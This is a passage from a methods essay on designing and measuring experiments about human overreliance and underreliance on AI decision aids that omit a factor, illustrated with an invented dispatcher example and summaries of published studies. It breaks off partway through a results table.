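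On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI alone scored 0.85, and an ideal combination of the AI with a radiologist who had the patient's history would have scored only 0.88. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own information properly, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. A hospital would find it hard to pick out the radiologists who benefit from the AI. Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 of the participants and found that neither the radiologists' characteristics nor their accuracy without the AI reliably predicted how much it helped them.

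### House prices with and without a photograph

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler task. Members of the public estimated the prices of 15 houses with help from an AI that used each house's street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. One group had the same facts as the AI, while the other also saw a photograph of each house, which the AI did not have. Each participant gave an estimate, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. The researchers recruited 120 people and analysed data from 101 after removing those with implausible or outlying answers.

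The average errors, in dollars, fill all four cells:

| | No photograph (53 people) | Photograph (48 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's estimate | 251,282 | 200,510 |
| After seeing the AI's estimate | 160,095 | 148,009 |

The AI's average error was $163,080. People who had the photograph and the AI's estimate did significantly better, while people without the photograph did about as well as the AI. So people can improve on an aid's estimates when they have information it lacks, even with no training and only two practice houses.

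The photograph reduced people's errors by $50,772 when they worked alone, but by only $12,086 after they had seen the AI's estimate. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because the AI had already removed much of the error that the photograph would have corrected. People may also have set aside what they saw in the photograph. The averages in the table can't separate these two explanations.

Hemmer and colleagues calculated how much the AI's average error would fall if the closer of the person's first estimate and the AI's were always used for each house. For people with the photograph, it would fall by $61,970. They achieved $27,860 of that reduction, or 45%. People without the photograph achieved 34% of a smaller possible reduction. The photograph therefore increased how much people could improve on the AI's estimates, and it also seems to have helped them recognise when they could.

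Those with the photograph then lost a net $12,789 of their gain, mainly by moving away from the AI on houses where its estimate had been closer than theirs, which left them with a $15,071 improvement over the AI. The same people followed the AI too closely on some houses and too loosely on others, as expected if they gave its estimate a constant weight.

The main weakness of the design is that the unaided estimates always came first. Writing down a figure before seeing the AI's could make people hold on to it, and most operators don't write one down first at work. The photograph is also a mild omitted factor, because it shifts the price up or down, whereas an exhausted crew can change the right decision from yes to no.

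### Choosing between targets with facts missing

An experimenter also needs to know how many mistakes people make with incomplete information when they have no aid. Sealy and Feigh (2021), in *Impact of Missing Information and Strategy on Decision Making Performance*, asked 30 participants to act as anti-aircraft coordinators on a ship. Under time pressure, they had to decide which of two targets was the greater threat, using facts such as altitude, speed and size, some of which were missing. The task had no decision aid, so the experiment covers only the unaided half of the two-by-two design.

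Accuracy depended on both how many facts participants had and which facts were missing. Participants did better when more facts were complete pairs, meaning they knew the same fact about both targets. For example, a participant who knows the speed of both targets can compare them directly, while one who knows the speed of one and the altitude of the other has just as many facts but has to guess before comparing the targets. In the easy tasks, where complete pairs were plentiful, extra facts lowered accuracy.

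In the last two blocks, participants also had to say what they assumed about each missing fact. The most accurate tenth tended to dismiss the less important gaps as irrelevant, while the least accurate tenth filled in nearly everything. Each group was only three of the 30 participants, so this is weak evidence at best. Sealy (2023), in *Understanding and Supporting Decision Making in Denied and Degraded Environments*, extended the work to six experiments and found that the distribution of missing facts predicted accuracy in all of them. He also tested two kinds of decision aid, one that changed the information displayed and one that predicted the better option. Both made people faster and more accurate.

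Sealy and Feigh's results on practice may matter most to anyone planning a two-by-two experiment. Their participants had trained until their accuracy levelled off, but both accuracy and speed still depended significantly on the order of the blocks. If everyone works first without the aid and then with it, some of the aid's apparent benefit could be due to practice. The usual remedy is to randomise the order or to give each person only one condition.

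### Choosing the cases

The share of critical cases in an experiment can determine whether the score appears to help or harm. In the invented table, when dispatchers with the note also had the score, their error rate was 10 percentage points lower in ordinary cases and 30 points higher in critical ones. If half the jobs in the experiment are critical, the score raises their overall error rate from 15% to 25%. If one job in twenty is critical, it lowers the rate from 19.5% to 11.5%. The two effects cancel out when one job in four is critical. Two research teams could observe identical behaviour and publish opposite conclusions, so they should report the two kinds of case separately and then weight them by how often each occurs at work.

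Weighting won't fix everything, because the share of critical jobs also changes how people behave. A dispatcher who finds that the score is wrong half the time will soon stop following it. A realistic share avoids this but requires many more cases. If one job in twenty is critical, a participant who judges 60 jobs sees only three critical ones.

The ordinary cases need as much thought as the critical ones. If the note says "exhausted" in every critical case and "rested" in every ordinary one, participants can get every case right by cancelling whenever they read "exhausted", and researchers will learn nothing about whether participants use the score. Some ordinary cases should contain an exhausted crew and a score so low that the job should still go ahead, like the 5% job in the previous section. Others should contain noise, such as a foreman who only sounds bored. Without such cases, researchers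 can detect overreliance but hardly any underreliance.

### Who sets the right answer

Hemmer and colleagues could check estimates against listed prices, but soft factors rarely have such a convenient benchmark. There will be no record of whether a crew was too tired to work, especially if the job never went ahead.

When a definitive right answer isn't available, researchers usually rely on a panel of experts instead. Agarwal and colleagues did so partly because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and partly because the existing tests suffer from the selective labels problem. Their conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with other definitions of the right answer, including a lower threshold and a version limited to patients on whom the panel's view was clear. The alternative yes-or-no definitions agreed with the original in at least 88.9% of cases.

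A panel on crew fatigue should know the crew's condition, as the Mount Sinai panel knew the patients' histories. Otherwise, its answers will leave out the same information as the aid. The panel should not see the aid's score, since the score could influence its members as it could the participants. If experienced dispatchers still disagree about a case, that case has no clear right answer and can't be used to show that anyone made an error.

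Another approach is to give participants enough information to work out the correct decision. The researchers could tell them that the score is well calibrated, that exhaustion is three times as common among jobs that go wrong, and that an accident is four times as bad as a needless cancellation. Bayes' rule then gives one correct decision for each job. This is somewhat less realistic, because people aren't given likelihood ratios on real jobs, but it lets researchers conclude that a participant reasoned badly, not just that she disagreed with a panel.

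Experimenters often accuse participants of bias without sufficient grounds. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, examined 39 studies that claimed to have found biased behaviour. Only 10 had given participants enough information, in at least one condition, to support the claim. A dispatcher who doesn't know how bad an accident is compared with a delay may cancel fewer jobs than the researcher thinks she should, yet still act consistently with her own preferences.

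### Who takes part and what they know

Members of the public are cheap and easy to recruit, but they may not know what to do with the omitted factor. A student who reads that a foreman has lost track twice might not realise how dangerous that is near a power line. If she sends the crew out, she may do so out of ignorance rather than overreliance. In that case, the group with the note and no score will also have a high error rate in critical cases, and the result would provide very little evidence about dispatchers.

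Experts have the relevant knowledge, but they cost more and they bring habits from their own workplaces. Agarwal and colleagues paid the companies that supplied most of their radiologists piece rates of $7.50 to $13, and about 60% of the participants had used AI tools for radiology before. Experience can also change the result of an experiment and not just its level of accuracy. In the house-price experiment by Holstein and colleagues, training that made participants more aware of what the model lacked harmed the predictions of those with less experience of browsing homes. (A later section examines such prompts.)

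Researchers also have to decide whether to tell participants what the aid leaves out. Agarwal and colleagues told their radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray, and had them answer comprehension questions before they started. The radiologists are therefore unlikely to have made mistakes because they thought the AI had read the patient's history.

If researchers don't say what a "job risk" score includes, a dispatcher may reasonably assume that it covers the state of the crew. She then follows a low score despite the foreman's condition because she thinks his condition is already included. The outcome is just as bad as if she had trusted the aid too much, but it comes from a false belief about the aid and needs a different remedy. Whether to tell participants what the score includes depends on the workplace the experiment is meant to represent. If the company's real dispatchers have never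 learned what goes into the score, participants shouldn't either, and the researchers can ask them at the end what they thought it included.

### How many people

Much of the evidence in this field rests on small samples, so it helps to know what a small sample can detect. Suppose researchers want to compare the two groups that have the note, and expect errors in critical cases to be 10% without the score and 40% with it. They accept a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the power). With p₁ and p₂ for the two error rates and p̄ for their average, a standard formula for the number of people per group is:

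n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve for the chosen significance level and power. With p̄ at 0.25, the first term in the square brackets is 1.200 and the second is 0.483. Squaring their sum gives 2.83, and dividing that by 0.3², or 0.09, gives 31.5. The researchers need about 32 people per group, or 128 across all four groups, if each person decides one critical case.

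But an effect of 30 percentage points is very large. By the same formula, detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20% takes 199 people per group. An experiment with 32 per group would probably miss that difference, even though an aid that doubles the rate of dangerous errors is unsafe. A small study that finds no significant effect is therefore weak evidence that an omission does no harm.

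Seeing the aid's output can also shrink the effect researchers want to measure. Hemmer and colleagues planned for a difference of 0.8 standard deviations between groups, which required 86 people. The photograph's effect was 0.92 when people worked alone but 0.59 when they had the AI's estimate. A team that bases its sample size on unaided performance may recruit too few people to study aided performance.

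Giving each person several critical cases helps, but ten decisions by one dispatcher provide less information than one decision by each of ten dispatchers, because someone who follows the score once is likely to follow it again. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.3, the number of decisions required rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. Researchers would then need about 118 decisions per group instead of 32, so each group would need 12 people with ten cases each. The cases are also a sample, and one oddly worded note could mislead everybody who reads it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated margins of error that accounted for both repeated radiologists and repeated patients.

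## Measuring overreliance and underreliance

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the operator's final decision matches the aid's recommendation. Any company can compute it from its logs, but it is a poor guide to how well operators use the aid.

### Why a plain agreement rate misleads

In a hypothetical test, dispatchers decide 200 jobs with the risk score in front of them. The score points to the right decision in 160 ordinary cases and to the wrong one in 40 critical cases. The dispatchers follow it in 144 of the ordinary cases and 26 of the critical ones. They are therefore wrong in 65% of the critical cases, but their overall agreement with the score, 170 of 200 jobs or 85%, might reassure a manager.

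If unaided dispatchers who know the same things about the crews err in 25% of the critical cases, the aid adds 40 percentage points.

Dispatchers could agree with the score 85% of the time and still perform much better or much worse than those in the test. If they followed the score in all 160 ordinary cases and only 10 critical ones, they would be right 95% of the time. If they followed it in 130 ordinary cases and all 40 critical ones, they would be right 65% of the time. The dispatchers in the test are right in 158 cases, or 79%, which is slightly worse than following the score every time.

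### Switching to good advice and resisting bad advice

Part of the agreement may have nothing to do with the aid, because the dispatcher would have made the same decision anyway. To find out, researchers can ask for an answer before showing the score and another afterwards. Suppose the invented test had done this, and the first answers were as accurate as those of the unaided dispatchers:

| Type of case | First answer | Number of cases | Final answer right |
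|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (score right) | Right | 112 | 112 |
| Ordinary (score right) | Wrong | 48 | 32 |
| Critical (score wrong) | Right | 30 | 14 |
| Critical (score wrong) | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

In 122 of the 200 cases, the first answer already matched the score. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, exclude such cases because nobody can tell from them whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. They use two measures for the rest:

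Relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

Relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept / cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice

The dispatchers' relative AI reliance is 32/48, or 67%, and their relative self-reliance is 14/30, or 47%. A perfect operator would score 100% on both. A careless operator can still score 100% on one of them, because always following the aid gives 100% relative AI reliance and 0% relative self-reliance, and never following it gives the reverse.

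Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The researchers picked 16 reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict kept 71.9% of their correct first answers when the AI was wrong (relative self-reliance). When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer only 29.6% of the time (relative AI reliance). The researchers would have missed this larger problem, underreliance, if they had counted only how often participants accepted wrong advice. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9%. Relative self-reliance was 69.5%, and the drop from 71.9% could be due to chance.

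An interface can also improve one measure while worsening the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw example-based explanations switched to correct advice more often than those who saw feature-based ones, but they were worse at resisting wrong advice than participants who saw no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it only about 38% to 40% of the time, with or without explanations.

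The excluded cases may be important when an aid omits a factor. In the invented test, the dispatchers began with the wrong answer in 10 critical cases and the score matched it, but neither measure counts these errors. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people may scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. A dispatcher who already means to send the crew might see a low score and decide not to ring the foreman. Researchers should therefore also report the error rate across all critical cases.

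### The same decisions under different definitions

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found no agreed set of measures. Most studies used several:

| Measure | Studies using it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Overreliance rate | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Underreliance rate | 8 |
| Agreement with the AI | 8 |
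| Switching after seeing the AI's advice | 8 |

The review sorts the definitions behind these measures into three views. Ten studies used the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final decision. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' view, which also includes the person's first answer and excludes cases where it matched the advice. The remaining two used a "dominance" view, which is based on whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

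The choice of definition can change the results considerably. Under the traditional definition, the dispatchers overrelied in 26 of 40 critical cases (65%) and underrelied in 16 of 160 ordinary ones (10%). Under Schemmer and colleagues' definition, they overrelied in 16 of 30 cases (53%) and underrelied in 16 of 48 (33%). The same decisions therefore make underreliance look minor under the first definition and serious under the second.

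The labels can also conflict. Switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view but appropriate reliance under the other two. Comparing percentages between studies therefore requires checking which cases each study counted.

Raees and Papangelis also found that studies paid less attention to underreliance than to overreliance, and that 20 of the 22 used lay participants. Most measures treat advice as either right or wrong and the person's response as either acceptance or rejection. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model's answer can be partly correct. If a doctor accepts a chatbot's diagnosis but rejects its urgency rating, a single yes-or-no score can't record both decisions.

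### Weight of advice for numerical estimates

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the aid. Researchers measure how far they move with the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (aid's estimate − first estimate)

A value of 0 means the person ignored the aid, and 1 means they adopted its estimate. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), a preprint whose own experiments are described below, reports that in research on advice generally, people typically move about a third of the way toward the advice.

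The earlier shop manager example shows what the measure leaves out. The algorithm predicted 100 sales on both days. On the ordinary day, she changed her estimate from 80 to 94, so her weight of advice was 14/20, or 0.7. On the festival day, she changed it from 130 to 109, so her weight of advice was −21/−30, also 0.7.

The right answers were 100 and 150, so she should have used a weight of 1 on the ordinary day and −0.67 on the festival day, when she needed to move away from the algorithm's estimate. Researchers often cut off values below 0 and above 1, which would hide this kind of correction. The measure is also unstable when the person's first estimate is close to the algorithm's. If she had predicted 99 and settled on 102, her weight of advice would have been 3.

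The average weight of advice measures how much the aid influenced operators' estimates. To judge whether that influence was appropriate, researchers need to compare the weights in ordinary and critical cases and check the final estimates against the right answers.

### Separating sensitivity from the threshold for acting

A dispatcher can make more errors because she has become worse at telling dangerous jobs from safe ones, or because she has become more reluctant to cancel. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no decisions, separates the two. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person tells the two kinds of job apart:

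d′ = z(share of dangerous jobs cancelled) − z(share of safe jobs cancelled)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. A dispatcher who cancels 84% of dangerous jobs and 16% of safe ones has a d′ of 1 − (−1), or 2. A colleague who cancels 50% of dangerous jobs and 2% of safe ones also has a d′ of about 2, so she tells them apart about equally well but wants stronger evidence before she cancels. A third dispatcher, who cancels 69% of dangerous jobs and 31% of safe ones, has a d′ of only 1. A manager could ask the second dispatcher to act on weaker evidence, but the same instruction would not help the third tell dangerous jobs from safe ones.

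Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, explain how an aid's output should change the threshold. They express the threshold as a likelihood ratio, β. With P for the probability of danger, the best value for the dispatcher is:

β = [(1 − P) / P] × [harm of a needless cancellation / harm of an accident]

This is the break-even ratio from the section on Bayes' rule. Suppose the aid only issues a warning or doesn't, and never gives a percentage. If the risk is 30% after a warning and 5% without one, and an accident is still four times as bad as a needless cancellation, the best threshold is 0.58 after a warning and 4.75 without one. She should therefore cancel on quite weak evidence after a warning, but only on strong evidence without one.

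*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) reports that earlier research suggested people move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough. A dispatcher who used thresholds of 1.5 and 3 would cancel too few jobs after warnings and too many when the aid was silent. Both errors are underreliance, although she would look reckless in the first case and cautious in the second.

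Signal detection theory also gives a limit on how well the operator and the aid can do together. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives the formula:

Largest joint d′ = √(operator's d′² + aid's d′²)

If the operator's d′ is 1 and the aid's is 2, the limit for the two combined is 2.24. With equal numbers of safe and dangerous jobs, the aid alone would be right about 84% of the time and a perfect combination about 87%. If both had a d′ of 2, the combination could reach 92%. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) concludes that the benefit is often very small, especially when the operator and aid differ in ability. An operator who gives the aid too much or too little weight can do worse than the better of the two would alone.

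Overall measures such as d′ are averages, so they can hide how operators perform when an omitted factor matters. An operator with a low overall d′ may still be much better than the aid at recognising an exhausted crew. If there are enough cases, researchers should calculate d′ separately for jobs with and without the omitted factor.

### Why underreliance needs its own measure

Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, found that people made worse use of a diagnostic aid when it was more reliable. Their 127 participants performed a signal-detection task with and without the aid. The researchers varied the task's difficulty and the aid's reliability between participants, and compared each group's performance with the best it could have achieved using the aid.

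Participants always performed below the best possible level, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when an operator has the most to gain from an aid. *Leaving money on the table* attributes this pattern to people failing to rely more on the aid as it gets better or as the task gets harder, and reports a substantial loss of accuracy.

Douer and Meyer report a similar bias in two laboratory experiments. Participants who were poor at the task relied too little on a system that was much better at it. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, McCarley also describes a general tendency to disregard the advice of imperfect aids.

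A researcher who counted only overreliance would miss this and might recommend warnings that made it worse. However, these findings come from detection tasks and don't show how operators behave when they know something the aid lacks.

### Following too often or following in the wrong cases

In the invented test, the dispatchers were right in 79% of cases and the score alone would have been right in 80%, which suggests they should have followed the score more. But they made 26 errors by following it and only 16 by going against it, which suggests they should have followed it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found the same contradiction in published research and proposed a way to resolve it.

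In this framework, the final decision is a choice between the person's own answer and the AI's, and the reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person chooses the AI's. For the dispatchers, that is 48 out of 78, or 62%. The framework then compares the dispatchers with an ideal decision maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly.

How well the ideal performs depends on what the dispatchers knew. Suppose that in 36 of the 78 disagreements they had spoken to the foreman, and their own answer was right in 27. In the other 42 they had only a hunch, which was right in 3. The ideal would keep the dispatchers' answer in the 36 cases and follow the score in the 42. This gives a reliance level of 54% and the right answer in 66 disagreements. Adding the 112 ordinary cases in which the first answer and the score were both right brings the total to 178 out of 200, or 89%.

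At 62%, the dispatchers followed the score too often. To find out what this cost, Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real people did, but can choose the cases. Here, she would follow the score in all 42 hunch cases and in 6 of the others, and would be right in 175 cases on average, or 87.5%. The dispatchers' shortfall therefore has two parts:

- They lost 1.5 points (89% to 87.5%) by following the score too often. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss.
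- They lost 8.5 points (87.5% to 79%) by following it in the wrong cases, which is discrimination loss.

To compare experiments, the framework divides both losses by the most that combining the two sources could have gained. Let R be the ideal's performance, R₀ that of the better source alone, Rₘ that of the ideal with the real people's reliance level, and B the real people's performance:

Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

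Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

The dispatchers could have gained at most 9 points (89 − 80), so the losses are 0.17 and 0.94 of that gain. They add up to more than 1 because the dispatchers did worse than the score alone would have. Telling the dispatchers to follow the score less often would recover 1.5 points at best. They need help recognising when their own information should override the score.

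Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which participants answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. They found that participants did overrely on the AI, as the original paper had reported, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

In another reanalysed experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their answers. Researchers studying omitted factors should check for this before recruiting participants. If the operator's extra information could hardly improve the results, the experiment can't show whether she used it well.

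The framework also has difficulty with soft factors. The ideal can use only what the researchers recorded, so if the foreman's voice isn't in the data, the standard will be too low. Treating every case as unique sets the standard too high, because it effectively gives the ideal hindsight. In the invented test, the score was right in 48 of the 78 disagreements, so the best reliance level with hindsight would be 62%, the same as the dispatchers' actual level. Their reliance loss would be zero and their discrimination loss 16 points.

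Guo and colleagues use this hindsight version as an upper limit and calculate a lower limit by grouping similar cases. Their main conclusions held under both limits. The framework assumes a choice between two answers, so it doesn't yet cover numerical estimates, where people can settle on a value in between.

### Did the operator consider the omitted factor?

Researchers can't tell from a decision alone how the operator reached it. A dispatcher might cancel an exhausted crew's job because she dislikes night work, and be right without having thought about the crew. Or she might learn that the crew is exhausted, think it over and still send them out. Process measures record what an operator looked up, asked about or mentioned before deciding.

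One simple method is to put the crew's condition behind a button and log who presses it. Another is to ask for reasons and have coders mark whether the dispatcher mentions the crew. (A later section describes an experiment that scored whether people neglected traffic.) For the 40 critical cases in the invented test, the records might look like this:

| | Right decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
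| Looked up the crew's condition | 12 | 18 |
| Did not look it up | 2 | 8 |

Of the 26 errors, 18 came after a dispatcher had found out about the crew's fatigue. A reminder to check could prevent at most 8 errors, and probably fewer, since dispatchers who did check were still wrong more than half the time. The company would do better to help dispatchers judge how much fatigue should change the decision.

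*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares how much people reported relying on the AI with what they used to decide. Participants who reported relying on it more followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.43). They also used its explanations somewhat more. Participants who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less. A questionnaire about reliance, or about trust (covered in the next section), is therefore a weak substitute for recording what people consult.

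Process records also have weaknesses. A dispatcher can open a note without reading it, or mention the crew only to justify a decision she has already made. Asking for her reasons may also make her consider the crew when she otherwise wouldn't have. Researchers can check whether the crew's condition affects decisions by giving comparable groups of dispatchers the same job with either a rested or an exhausted crew. If dispatchers cancel 20% of the time with one crew and 60% with the other, the crew's condition affected their decisions. If the rates are the same, the crew's condition made no difference overall, whatever reasons the dispatchers gave.

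### When the operator declines to decide

Most experiments force participants to choose, but a real dispatcher can often hold a job while she rings another member of the crew, or pass the decision to a supervisor. This may be the best option in a borderline case. If an aid makes her less willing to do so, a study that forces a choice can't detect the change.

Marcoccia and colleagues measured overreliance in five experiments with 3,132 online participants. Each participant received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that the model almost always got wrong, so that participants who followed its advice were not just delegating to a reliable tool.

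With no money at stake, participants without AI declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, compared with between 1% and 6% when AI advice was available. The effect was just as strong in the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically. Across the experiments that scored accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 27.5% to 9.2% with AI advice. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

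Three of the experiments also tested payment. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the fourth experiment, which reminded them of the stakes before every question, the paid groups' answers divided as follows:

| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available | 8% | 16% | 76% |

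Accuracy fell by 11 points with AI, but accuracy alone doesn't show that the share of wrong answers rose by 44 points, mostly because people answered questions they would otherwise have skipped. Under the payment rule, participants without AI lost an average of about half a cent per question, while those with AI lost 6 cents.

Payment made people more careful. In the same experiment, paid participants asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants. When AI was available, paid participants were also right more often than unpaid ones. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would do less to encourage declining when AI was available, but its effect was modest and similar with and without AI.

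Asking participants to rate their confidence may also have changed their behaviour. In the third experiment, which asked for a rating after each answer, unpaid participants without AI declined to answer only 17% of the time. The researchers suspected that the rating encouraged guessing and dropped it from the next experiment, where the figure was 32%.

The researchers chose questions the model usually got wrong, so the study can't measure how often AI advice does harm in normal use. With an accurate aid, people should decline less often. Newer models the researchers checked, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the questions correctly, but all failed on the hardest. Film trivia is also very different from safety-critical work. The study did not record whether participants checked the advice elsewhere, so it lacks data that could explain how some of them avoided the AI's mistakes.

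In a test of dispatchers, researchers could record whether the dispatcher sends each job, cancels it or holds it for more information. They should report the share of held jobs separately for ordinary and critical cases, because holding jobs also has drawbacks. A dispatcher who held every job would never send out an exhausted crew but would leave the village without power every night.

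## Measuring trust and workload

Records of what dispatchers decided and looked up don't show what they thought of the score or how hard they found the work, so researchers usually ask them. Their answers can mislead when an aid omits a factor. A dispatcher may trust the score overall but not on the few jobs that matter most, and she may find the work easy because she never rang the foreman about the missing factor.

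### Questionnaires and single ratings

Most trust questionnaires list statements about a system and ask people how far they agree, often on a scale from 1 to 5. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) names three established ones: the Human-Computer Trust questionnaire, the Trust in Automation questionnaire and the Trust Scale. The first includes statements about the system's reliability and technical competence, how well the user understands it and how attached the user is to it.

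Using several statements makes the result less dependent on the wording of any one. However, people usually fill in the questionnaire once, at the end, so their answers cover the whole session. Researchers also tend to drop statements that don't suit their task. Spillner and colleagues left out two about different conditions of use and one about information the user enters, because these didn't apply to their participants. For an aid that omits a factor, those statements may be the most useful, because the dispatcher mainly doubts whether the score is reliable in unusual conditions and whether it takes account of what she knows.

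Other studies use a single rating. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), participants rated one statement about trusting the AI's suggestions after each block of questions. A single rating is more easily distorted by a careless answer, but it is quick enough to repeat after every job. Repeating the question may change people's behaviour, though, as the confidence ratings may have done in Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz.

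The timing of the ratings also affects what a study finds. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), participants rated a bathing robot three times. Their ratings of its reliability and competence fell when it began making deliberate errors, but by the third rating they had almost returned to the starting level, although the errors continued. Without the second rating, researchers would have concluded that the errors made no difference to trust.

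### What an average trust score hides

Suppose three dispatchers each judge 20 jobs, of which 16 are ordinary and 4 are critical. They know the crew's condition every time, and they rate their trust in the score for each job from 1 to 5. Their average ratings (invented) are:

| | Ordinary cases | Critical cases | All 20 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Beth | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Carol | 3.75 | 5 | 4 |

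Anna trusts the score when it is reliable and doubts it when the crew is exhausted. Beth trusts it equally in both cases. Carol does the opposite of Anna, perhaps because a low score is most comforting when she is worried. Their average ratings are the same, so the company would have seen no difference between them if each had given only one overall rating that matched her average.

Like an overall error rate, the average depends on the mix of jobs. If half the jobs were critical, Anna's average would fall to 3.25.

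The remedy is again to report the two kinds of case separately, along with the gap between them. The gap, which measures what Lee and See call resolution, is 2.5 for Anna, 0 for Beth and −1.25 for Carol. The dispatcher must know about the crew before she rates her trust, because otherwise she has no reason to trust the score less. She must also rate her trust before she finds out how the job went.

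Even Anna could make the wrong decision. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Bellamy, 2020) reports two experiments in which people and the AI were about equally good at the task. Showing people the AI's confidence in each case helped them match their trust to it, but this was not enough to improve their decisions. Bellamy suggests that improvement may also depend on whether people know enough to make up for the AI's errors. Anna does, but she still has to work out how much the foreman's condition should raise the risk.

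### How closely reported trust matches behaviour

Spillner and colleagues compared people's questionnaire answers with their behavior. The 298 people who completed the online study imagined working in a university's student support office. For each of 15 students, they saw the student's grades, exam results, family background, fees and debts, along with an AI's prediction. They then decided whether the student would graduate or was in danger of dropping out.

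The researchers scripted the AI to be wrong about 4 of the 15 students. That made it 73% accurate, close to the 70% that people had achieved in a trial run without it. Participants didn't learn whether they had been right until the end, so feedback could not affect their trust.

About half the participants used a 1-step workflow, in which they saw the AI's prediction straight away. The rest used a 2-step workflow, in which they answered on their own, saw the prediction and then gave a final answer. Within each workflow, about half also saw an explanation that highlighted the three facts most in line with the prediction.

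Participants' average trust was 3.22 out of 5, and they agreed with the AI 73% of the time. Those in the 2-step workflow changed their answer in 35% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. People who reported more trust agreed and switched more often, but both correlations were only 0.25, so reported trust accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in each behaviour. Agreeing and switching were much more closely correlated with each other (0.70). Participants who said they knew little about the subject reported less trust than the others but relied on the AI just as much.

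Spillner and colleagues conclude that reported trust and reliance are related but distinct, and that researchers should measure both. Other evidence supports this distinction. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports fairly low correlations between trust and compliance in two experiments. In a study by USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, neither Army aviators' general tendency to trust automation nor their trust in the system at the time predicted how much they used it.

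Averaging may partly explain why the relationship is weak. Anna and Beth have the same overall trust, but Anna will probably override the score more often when a crew is exhausted. A study that correlated their trust ratings with their decisions case by case might find a stronger relationship. The student task couldn't test this, because participants rated their trust only once and had no private information about the students.

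### Making people think first

The earlier study by Buçinca and colleagues is closer to the problem of omitted factors. The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested an answer and listed the ingredients it had recognised. In a quarter of cases it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, so it suggested replacing the wrong one. Participants could find the missing ingredient by looking at the photograph, much as the dispatcher can find out about the foreman by ringing him.

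Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation and, in one version, a note when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think before accepting the suggestion, which the researchers call cognitive forcing. They had to click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. Each participant used two of the study's designs, one after the other.

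The results when the AI was wrong were:

| | Right answer | Followed the AI | Other mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
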